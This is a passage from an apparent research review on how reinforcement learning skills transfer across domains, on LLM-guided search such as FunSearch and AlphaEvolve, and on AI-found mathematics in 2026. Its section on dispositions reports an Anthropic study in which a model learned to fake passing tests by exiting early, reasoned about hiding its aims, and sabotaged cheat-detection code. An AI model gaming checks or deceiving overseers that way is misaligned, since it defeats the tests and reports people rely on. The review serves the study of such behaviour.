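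Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on synthetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other early in mid-training. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average, while the later one gained 4.5. The later version's best run, one of 16, rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so reporting only that run would make random rewards look far more effective than they usually are.

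Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction alone brought out mathematical behaviour, and some of the random updates happened to strengthen it.

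### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether the training method affects transfer. They tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained by RL transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Because these models also differed in size and training data, they then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems.

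One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by SFT on solutions to the same problems written by a stronger model, after the team had discarded those with wrong answers. The table gives the percentage correct on some of the tests:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
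| Competitive programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had similar effects on mathematics, science and planning. The RL model also improved on all the other tests, while the SFT model got worse at programming and everyday language tasks.

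Some of the losses probably come from answers in the wrong format. The test of invented facts normally has yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is more likely to be misformatting its answers than to have lost its knowledge. Formatting errors still matter to users, but they are easier to fix than lost knowledge.

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

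index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics.

The RL model's index was 80 for other reasoning tests and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning. Both figures depend heavily on single tests. The planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, while the other three reasoning tests gained 26% on average. Leaving planning out reduces the index for other reasoning to about 15. The index can also be high because a model barely improved at mathematics, since the gain in mathematics is the denominator. This is why a second SFT model, trained on shorter solutions without extended thinking, scored 742 for other reasoning. The separate test scores are a better guide than the index, and RL still does better on them.

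The experiment compares RL with imitation of another model, so it doesn't establish that rewards themselves prevent forgetting. The RL model learned from its own text, while the SFT model learned from text in a different style. Fine-tuning a third copy on its own correct answers would have separated the effect of rewards from the effect of the training text.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

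Most comparisons between training on checkable and open-ended tasks change both the questions and the scoring method. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in each run.

The prompts came from competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or everyday conversation. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known one, or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score the whole response without seeing a correct answer. Conversational prompts have no single correct answer, so only the reward model could score them.

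| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | Science | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
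| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The conversation column gives the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by another language model and adjusted for response length.

The choice of prompts and reward hardly affected performance in mathematics and programming. Training on conversational prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics had a small advantage on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Conversational performance depended on both the prompts and the reward. With a verifier, the win rate stayed at 30% to 35%, while with the reward model it rose as the prompts became more open-ended. A second judge gave lower scores but the same order.

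Yin and colleagues conclude that training on conversation improves reasoning. For MATH-500, they checked whether the model had only learned to format its answers. In the four runs they examined, formatting errors fell from 1.8% to at most 0.8%, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. However, they counted responses that kept repeating a phrase or only restated the problem as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement may come from a base model learning to finish its answers.

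The programming gains look even less like a new skill. The model's programming score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics prompts, then reached 81.1% after five. The run took less than three hours, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early swings mainly to how quickly each run learned the response format. None of the runs used random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the final gain depended on the rewards reflecting response quality at all.

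Gains that don't come from learning the format are easier to see in a second starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions and hold a conversation. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its programming score by only 1.8 points, from 54.9% to 56.7%. Its score on conversation, which a program can't check, rose by only 2.5 points, from 20.8% to 23.3%, whereas training on conversation with the reward model raised that score to 35.1%.

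The science scores are too noisy to support firm conclusions. The test has 198 questions, and two runs of another configuration, with different random seeds, scored 4 points apart. The fall from 43.4% to 38.9% after training on web questions is a difference of nine questions. Still, the science score did not improve after training on questions drawn mostly from science and engineering.

### Mathematics, code, logic and science

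Transfer is also uneven between subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of training problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables. They trained separate copies of a 7- and a 32-billion-parameter base model, each on 3,000 problems from one subject. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects, while logic, program prediction and table reading improved mainly after training on the subject itself.

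Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining covered mathematics, programming and science far more thoroughly, so almost any RL can draw those skills out. On grid puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, two models that other groups had trained on mathematics scored 1% or less, while the model trained on all of Guru scored 39%. But the test gives partial credit, so even random guesses in the right format should earn some points. Scores near zero suggest that the mathematics models failed to write answers the program could mark, so the gap probably overstates the difference in logical skill.

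Li and colleagues' results on similar puzzles support this interpretation. RL on programming raised their 7-billion-parameter base model's average puzzle score by 13 points. The whole gain came from grid puzzles, where its score rose from 0.3% to 31%. It got slightly worse at puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 31.5% on the grid puzzles before any RL, and RL on programming raised that only to 32.1%.

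The instruction-tuned model still showed some transfer. Training on both kinds of logic puzzle raised its average mathematics score from 35.6% to 42.0%, and training on mathematics raised its puzzle score from 20.8% to 25.8%. Both kinds of training reduced its programming score, by 1.6 and 5.4 points.

Several model families have improved at mathematics after training on other subjects. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) removed all the mathematics questions from a multi-subject collection and trained models on the rest. They rewarded reasoning that made the model more confident in the reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, rose from 63.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500. An instruction-tuned Llama model rose from 50.1% to 54.1%, again a much smaller gain.

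Training on harder problems doesn't necessarily transfer better to other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems from the training data, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on basic programming fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on a mix of subjects avoided much of this loss and generally matched training on the target subject alone.

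The order of training also matters. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on conversation and then on mathematics lost 9 points on its conversation score. Training in the opposite order produced their highest MATH-500 score, 83.2%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) likewise reports that effects between subjects are asymmetric and depend on the order of training.

### Training on games

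Games provide a stricter test of transfer because they can leave out school subjects. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game against themselves, with rewards only for winning. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%. *Play to Generalize* (2025) similarly found that a model that also processes images improved at mathematics after RL on simple games such as Snake.

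Yin and colleagues used the same starting model, which allows a rough comparison. The model scored 79.8% on MATH-500 after training on mathematics, 79.2% after training on conversation and 78.2% after training on games. The two teams tested it slightly differently, but the similar scores suggest that all three kinds of training mostly brought out the same existing ability.

The gains were again smaller in models with more prior training. An instruction-tuned Llama model improved by 2.0 points on average. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned reasoning through distillation improved by 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%.

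The self-play experiments do include some evidence that the content of game training affects how much it improves reasoning. A model that played against random opponents collapsed instead of improving. One that always played against the same Gemini model improved less than one that played against itself, because it learned to exploit its opponent's fixed weaknesses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether agents trained in one game could play others. In matches between models that had each trained on one game, the model trained on poker won 92% of its games of Pig, a dice game none of them had practised, and the model trained on negotiation won 1%. These results are not clear evidence that skill with probabilities transferred from poker, because every one of these models won at least 97% of its games of Pig against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as did an instruction-tuned model with no game training.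 The model trained on all three games beat that instruction-tuned model more clearly on two other unfamiliar games, by 32% to 25% at Snake and by 84% to 76% at a game of deception.

The table sets gains and losses outside the training subject side by side. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and scores are percentages.

| Study | Starting model | Trained on | Example of a gain | Example of a loss |
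|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | 14B base | Mathematics, by RL | Programming, 29.7 to 40.6 | None in eight tests |
| Huan and colleagues | 14B base | Mathematics, by SFT | Science, 42.6 to 55.9 | Programming, 29.7 to 21.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | 4B base | Conversation | Mathematics, 71.6 to 79.2 | None in seven tests |
| Li and colleagues | 7B instruction-tuned | Mathematics | Puzzles, 20.8 to 25.8 | Programming, 72.9 to 67.4 |
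| Li and colleagues | 7B instruction-tuned | Puzzles | Mathematics, 35.6 to 42.0 | Programming, 72.9 to 71.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 7B instruction-tuned | Programming | Liar puzzles, 10.1 to 17.6 | Number game, 24.4 to 22.6 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 4B base | Three games | AIME 2024, 9.6 to 19.7 | None in eight tests |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 7B reasoning model | Three games | Average, 60.4 to 61.8 | None in eight tests |

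### Why skills carry over

One explanation is that different tasks reward the same habits, such as splitting a problem into cases, checking a step, or going back after a mistake. Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions produced by the model they were training. Late in training, that model considered cases one by one in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, since few mathematics problems call for it. The habits may have spread from games to mathematics, but case analysis is common in mathematics anyway, so these counts don't establish that the games caused it.

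Checking and backtracking help with competition problems, but these habits can also spread to tasks where they get in the way, such as writing a short email. When Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email, the SFT model, which had learned from long mathematical solutions, filled its response with words like "Wait", "Alternatively" and "check".

A second explanation is that the model already had the skills before RL. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo 2 that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for the first version and 55% for the second. Pretraining had evidently given the second version something that its initial score did not reflect. The speed of some gains also supports this explanation. In Yin and colleagues' study, about 1,000 conversational prompts raised the programming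 score to 83.5%, and 5,000 raised it no further. If this is the main mechanism, transfer should work best in fields that the pretraining data cover well and do little for skills that nobody has written about.

The third explanation is that RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model less outside mathematics than SFT does. RL mostly adjusts the probabilities of things the model already writes, whereas SFT trains it to reproduce text from another source. Huan and colleagues measured how far each trained model's next-token probabilities had shifted from the original model's, where 0 means no change. On instruction-following tasks, the shift was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained on shorter solutions.

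Small changes can explain why RL does less damage, but not why it improves performance in other subjects. Measurements inside the network are also less clear. On tasks that need little reasoning, internal activity had shifted by almost the same amount in the RL model (36.9) and the SFT model trained on long solutions (38.2), although the RL model's average score was 53% and the SFT model's was 21%.

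### Dispositions can spread further than skills

Unlike a skill, which applies only to certain tasks, a disposition such as honesty or a tendency to cheat can affect almost anything a model does. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which training on a narrow set of tasks changed a model's behaviour far outside them.

The researchers gave a pretrained model documents on ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real programming tasks where it could cheat that way. One trick was to make the program exit early with a success signal, so that the system recorded a pass even though the code did not work. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways training never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned about hiding its real aims.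 When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, which testing only in conversation would have missed. Good behaviour therefore spread less widely than bad behaviour had, perhaps because the conversations looked so different from the agent tasks.

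Changing the wording of the training prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learns to associate cheating with other bad conduct during pretraining, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. If so, the way training on an action generalises depends partly on what the model associates with that action.

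Because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable, the rates do not measure how often ordinary training has this effect. The experiment does show that training can transfer between tasks with different subject matter, since training on programming affected whether the model was deceptive about its goals, although the two share no technical skill. A model that has learned to satisfy a test suite without solving the problem could carry the same tendency into scientific work and report a result that its data do not support, with no test suite to catch it.

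## How do search and automatic checking reach answers a model rarely gives?

A program can ask a language model for thousands of answers to an open problem, check each one automatically, keep the best, show them to the model and ask for improvements. This loop can get past the model's likeliest answer, which tends to be conventional. Critics take that tendency as a reason to expect nothing new from the model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the loop with natural selection. The loop also carries out Sutton's three steps of variation, evaluation and retention. Since 2023 such loops have produced new mathematics, even with models much weaker than today's.

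### Turning rarity into cost

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. An answer the model gives once in a million attempts therefore takes about a million attempts to find. With a perfect checker, the failures use up only computing time. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the search would cost about $1,000.

Independent sampling soon becomes too expensive. At $0.001 per attempt, finding an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance would cost about $1 billion. Keeping partial successes is far cheaper. Suppose a solution needs three improvements, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The chance of making all three in a single attempt is one in a billion, so finding the solution that way would cost about $1 million. If the checker can detect each improvement separately, the search needs only about 3,000 attempts, which cost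 about $3. The search can therefore reach an answer the model would almost never write in one attempt, even though no single step was very unlikely.

Building on the best earlier attempts requires a score that rises with partial progress. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects complete proofs doesn't provide one. The best-scoring attempt can be a dead end, so most systems keep a varied collection of attempts.

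### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also passes a wrong one with probability *f*. When right answers are rare,

share of accepted answers that are right ≈ *p* / (*p* + *f*).

If one attempt in a million is right and the checker passes one wrong answer in a thousand, a billion attempts yield about 1,000 right answers and a million wrong ones that pass. Only about one accepted answer in a thousand is right, and more attempts add to both groups without changing that proportion.

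In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming. They used a basic set of tests as the checker and a much larger set to determine which programs worked. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the basic tests despite being wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When a wrong program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. These figures are for models from 2024, but the same arithmetic applies to any model.

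A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If two such checks each passed one wrong answer in a thousand, about half of the accepted answers in the example would be right. Running the same check twice doesn't help if it passes the same wrong answers both times.

The formula can also be too optimistic about a loop that learns from its scores. Once a wrong answer scores well, the loop feeds it back to the model as an example to improve on, and the search moves towards answers that the checker overrates. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at IBM in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, while looking for quantum error-correcting codes, which spread information over many quantum bits to protect it. A code's distance is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the information undetected.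 Calculating it exactly is hard in general, so researchers often use a fast estimate that can be too high.

The search first settled on codes that seemed to store a lot of information but had a distance of only 2, too low to correct any error. For one of them, the fast method for estimating distance gave a value of up to 14 after 1.5 million trials, while an exact method found the true value in under a second. Across the project, the estimates were up to 12 times too high. Another apparent record turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side. After adding exact calculations and tests for duplicates, the team had 465 distinct candidate codes, for about $400 in model fees.

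Many sciences have no such exact method. A statistical test at the usual 5% threshold passes one false hypothesis in 20. If one hypothesis in 100 is true and the test detects every true one, only about 17% of the accepted hypotheses are true. If one in a million is true, the share falls to about one in 50,000. A model that generates ideas faster then helps little unless its ideas are also more often right, or somebody pays for enough independent replications to remove the false ones.

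### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch worked on problems whose answers can be checked exactly with little compute. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension (lines can wrap around the edges). In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before this work had 496.

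The researchers wrote a short program that builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. The first version of this function gave every point the same priority. In each round, FunSearch picked two earlier versions, favouring short ones with high scores, and asked the model to write a new one. It then ran the new version and scored it by the number of points in the resulting cap set. Several separate populations of programs evolved in parallel, and every four hours FunSearch replaced the programs in the worse half of the populations with copies of the best programs from the other half.

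FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, but only four of 140 runs reached that size. The programming model it used, Codey, had no training on the problem. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples.

The model's tendency to write conventional code may have helped, because such code can produce an unfamiliar object as long as the object has a simple description. A list of 512 points in eight dimensions looks like nothing in the training data, but the short function that generates it looks like ordinary code. In a related problem, fewer than 1% of the solutions have a certain symmetry, yet all three successful runs found symmetric ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this partly to the search's bias toward short programs and partly to the model's tendency to write code as people do.

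### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch usually evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions because it uses stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. A person writes a program that scores any candidate solution, and supplies a working first attempt, which can be very crude.
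2. AlphaEvolve chooses an earlier program to improve and several others as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model proposes edits. In the 2025 experiments, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad candidates early.
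5. It stores the program and its scores in a database that preserves variety as well as quality, then returns to the second step.

The best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to 49 with a saving similar to Karatsuba's for whole numbers. For 56 years, nobody had a method that used fewer, worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48. This is only 2% fewer than Strassen's method, but the saving compounds with each repetition. Matrices about a million numbers wide allow ten levels of repetition, which increases the saving to 19%.

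The language models made 15 successive edits to improve a program that searches numerically for such methods, rather than writing out the 48 multiplications themselves. Some edits added random noise to help the search explore, and others pushed its results towards whole and half numbers. The scoring program rounded the results to such numbers so that they could be checked exactly.

AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

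### Guided guesses and random changes

Random changes to a program also produce variation, so a search with a good checker might find the same results without a language model. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) compares random edits with a language model, Codey, on a problem whose full solution is a set of 3,003 vectors. The search found the full set in two of five runs with Codey, using about two million programs. When the researchers replaced Codey with random edits, such as inserting an operation or changing a constant, every run fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

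The researchers had tuned the random edits to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable, which gave the edits an advantage in the comparison. Even so, the random edits did better than the researchers expected, which suggests that the fixed part of the program and the selection process contribute a lot. When the researchers removed either the fixed part or the feedback from earlier attempts, no run found the full set. Novikov and colleagues also got worse results on matrix multiplication when they gave the model the same starting program every time, or used only a small model.

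On other problems, elaborate selection seems to matter less. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A method that showed the model earlier working programs, chosen without regard to score, did at least as well on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

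How people posed the problem made a larger difference. In a problem from Fourier analysis where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three tested methods stopped at 0.3521 too. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

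Some of the gains from these loops come just from tuning numerical constants. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems. Tuning constants was the most common edit, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers also took 15 mathematical programs from the middle of a run and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using just 24 evaluations. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. On programming contests, where hidden tests were available, two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems.

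### Training on the open problem itself

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning to train the model on the single open problem it is trying to solve. They argue that a discovery requires ideas beyond both the training data and existing human knowledge, so no dataset prepared in advance can cover it, but the model's own scored attempts are training data about that problem. They compare a model with fixed weights to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment but can't learn from failed attempts.

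The model does not need to become good at other problems, or even do well on average at this one, because a single excellent solution is enough. The training rule reflects this. Suppose four attempts score 1, 2, 2 and 3. Ordinary RL would encourage the best attempt, discourage the worst and leave the two average ones alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues weight each attempt by *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is its score and β sets how strongly training favours the best, then divide by the average weight and subtract 1. With β = 2, the four results are −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and +2.10. Training now discourages the middling attempts too. (The full rule also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.)

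Each run used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and cost about $500. A run had 50 training steps, with 512 attempts in each. New attempts usually started from earlier solutions. The system favoured solutions that had led to high scores but also returned to some it had rarely tried.

A contest to speed up a calculation used in protein-structure prediction shows what each part contributed. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds on one type of chip. The table gives the time taken by the best program from each version of the method, all with the same number of attempts:

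| | Attempts start from scratch | Attempts build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trained on the problem | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch, but it cut the time by 42% when attempts could build on earlier ones. Only training combined with building on earlier attempts beat the human entry. The contest's organisers judged the winning strategy similar to that of the best human programs but better executed, so it was not a new kind of solution.

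In mathematics, the team improved a bound in Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem. If one splits the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal halves, some difference between a number in one half and a number in the other must occur often. The problem is to find how few times the most common difference can occur, as a fraction of *n*, when *n* is large. AlphaEvolve had shown that the answer is at most 0.380924, and the new method lowered this to 0.380876, closing about 2.5% of the gap to the best known lower bound. Drawing 25,600 independent answers from the untrained model gave 0.380906, so more than a third of the improvement was possible without training or reuse.

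The method also produced programs that would have won two past programming contests. It fell short of AlphaEvolve's record on another inequality, and in a second contest on chip programs it did not significantly beat the best human. It currently works only on problems with graded scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave for future work problems with right-or-wrong answers and problems that no program can check.

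### Who makes the discovery?

These systems divide the work between a model, a search loop and the people who choose the problem and write the scoring function. Novikov and colleagues say that people define "what" and AlphaEvolve works out "how". But deciding what to score can be a large part of the research. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made new discoveries, and advised on how to pose them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

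How much each contributor mattered differs between results. For 4 × 4 matrices, the goal and the measure of success had been public for decades, so most of the credit for the new method belongs to AlphaEvolve and its builders. In the Fourier problem, every search method reached 0.3482 once people had reformulated it, so the reformulation was the decisive step.

One of FunSearch's results probably required both the automated search and the researchers' insight. FunSearch found a program that raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2202.

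Training on the open problem makes the model and the loop harder to separate, because the search results change the weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that they suggested no ideas while the system worked on one of the inequalities, so there is a stronger case for crediting the system with the method it found there. But they count any score above the best known one as a discovery, so whoever writes the scoring function must make sure that a higher score is meaningful. Their system also beat the standard methods on a test of removing noise from single-cell measurements of gene activity. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed that result for them, warned that a better score on such a test may not lead to new biological insight.

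## Were the mathematical results of 2026 new ideas or new combinations?

Mathematicians have mostly found new combinations of known tools in the 2026 results they understand well enough to judge. Leading experts had missed some of these combinations for decades. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most important of the results, is too recent for anyone to say how new its ideas are. Before these successes, models were several times wrongly credited with solving open problems that people had already solved.

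### Answers that were already in the literature

In October 2025 GPT-5 had only found old papers, and a problem credited to GPT-5.2 that Christmas also turned out to have been settled already. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user of the Erdős problems website pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

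We can't tell from the proof alone whether the model worked out the answer afresh or partly remembered it. The label "open" was also weak evidence that a problem was unsolved. It meant that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, knew of no solution, and he could have missed one, since Erdős alone wrote more than 1,000 papers. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini on 700 problems labeled open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so nine of the 13 answers were already in print.

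This mistake is much less likely with a famous problem, because generations of specialists have looked for a solution and would know if one had already been found. The solutions that models found to well-known problems later in 2026 are therefore better evidence of discovery than their solutions to obscure ones, although a new proof can still depend heavily on published ideas.

### The unit distance conjecture

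In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the right spacing gives more. On a grid with spacing 1, two points are √*m* apart when the squares of the steps across and up add to *m*. Counting different orders and signs separately, 5 is a sum of two squares in 8 ways, 5 × 13 = 65 in 16 ways, and 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 in 32 ways. Almost every point of a very large grid therefore has 32 others at a distance of √1,105, and dividing the spacing by √1,105 makes those distances 1.

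Including more primes of this kind raises the count, but slowly. The grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In their version the exponent stays at about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for arbitrarily large sets of points, and any fixed amount above 1, however small, refutes the conjecture.

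The model generalised Erdős's own construction. A grid point (*a*, *b*) can stand for the number *a* + *b*√−1, and the model replaced these numbers with larger number systems that also contain solutions of other polynomial equations. In the mathematicians' simplified proof, for example, the systems include √5 and √13. The numbers in such a system form a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions, and projecting part of that lattice onto a plane gives the points of the new construction.

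If a system of size *f* gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* pairs, the number of pairs is at least *n*^(log *B*/log *A*), where *n* is the number of points. With *A* = 100 and *B* = 110, the exponent is about 1.02 however large *f* becomes. The hard part is keeping *B* above *A* as *f* grows without limit. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s gives an infinite tower of number systems whose lattices do not become too sparse. A counting argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh shows that there are enough steps of length 1.

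Both tools were in the literature, and mathematicians had already used such towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Alon and colleagues identify the growth of *f* as a new ingredient in this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, explains why people would have dismissed it. If one keeps the number system fixed and takes more and more points, as Erdős did, every system gives the same bound as the ordinary grid, so that calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size grow, but the calculation seemed frightening, and of a kind that often doesn't work out.

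The nine differ on how much credit the idea deserves. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have needed, among other things, a willingness to spend serious time trying to disprove the conjecture and a good knowledge of a branch of number theory that few geometers study.

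The model produced the mathematical argument in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the write-up. Sawin later found a simpler version that needs only one prime instead of many. Bloom and three others soon used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which held that a set of real numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The model's argument therefore meets one part of the higher standard in RAND's commentary, that people should be able to build on a discovery.

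A second system has since reached much the same idea. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers ran a team of agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents had a 22-page draft with the same central construction. This suggests that models from more than one company could find the combination. The evidence would be weaker if the instructions revealed that the conjecture was false, because knowing to look for a disproof rather than a proof removes much of the difficulty.

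### The Jacobian conjecture

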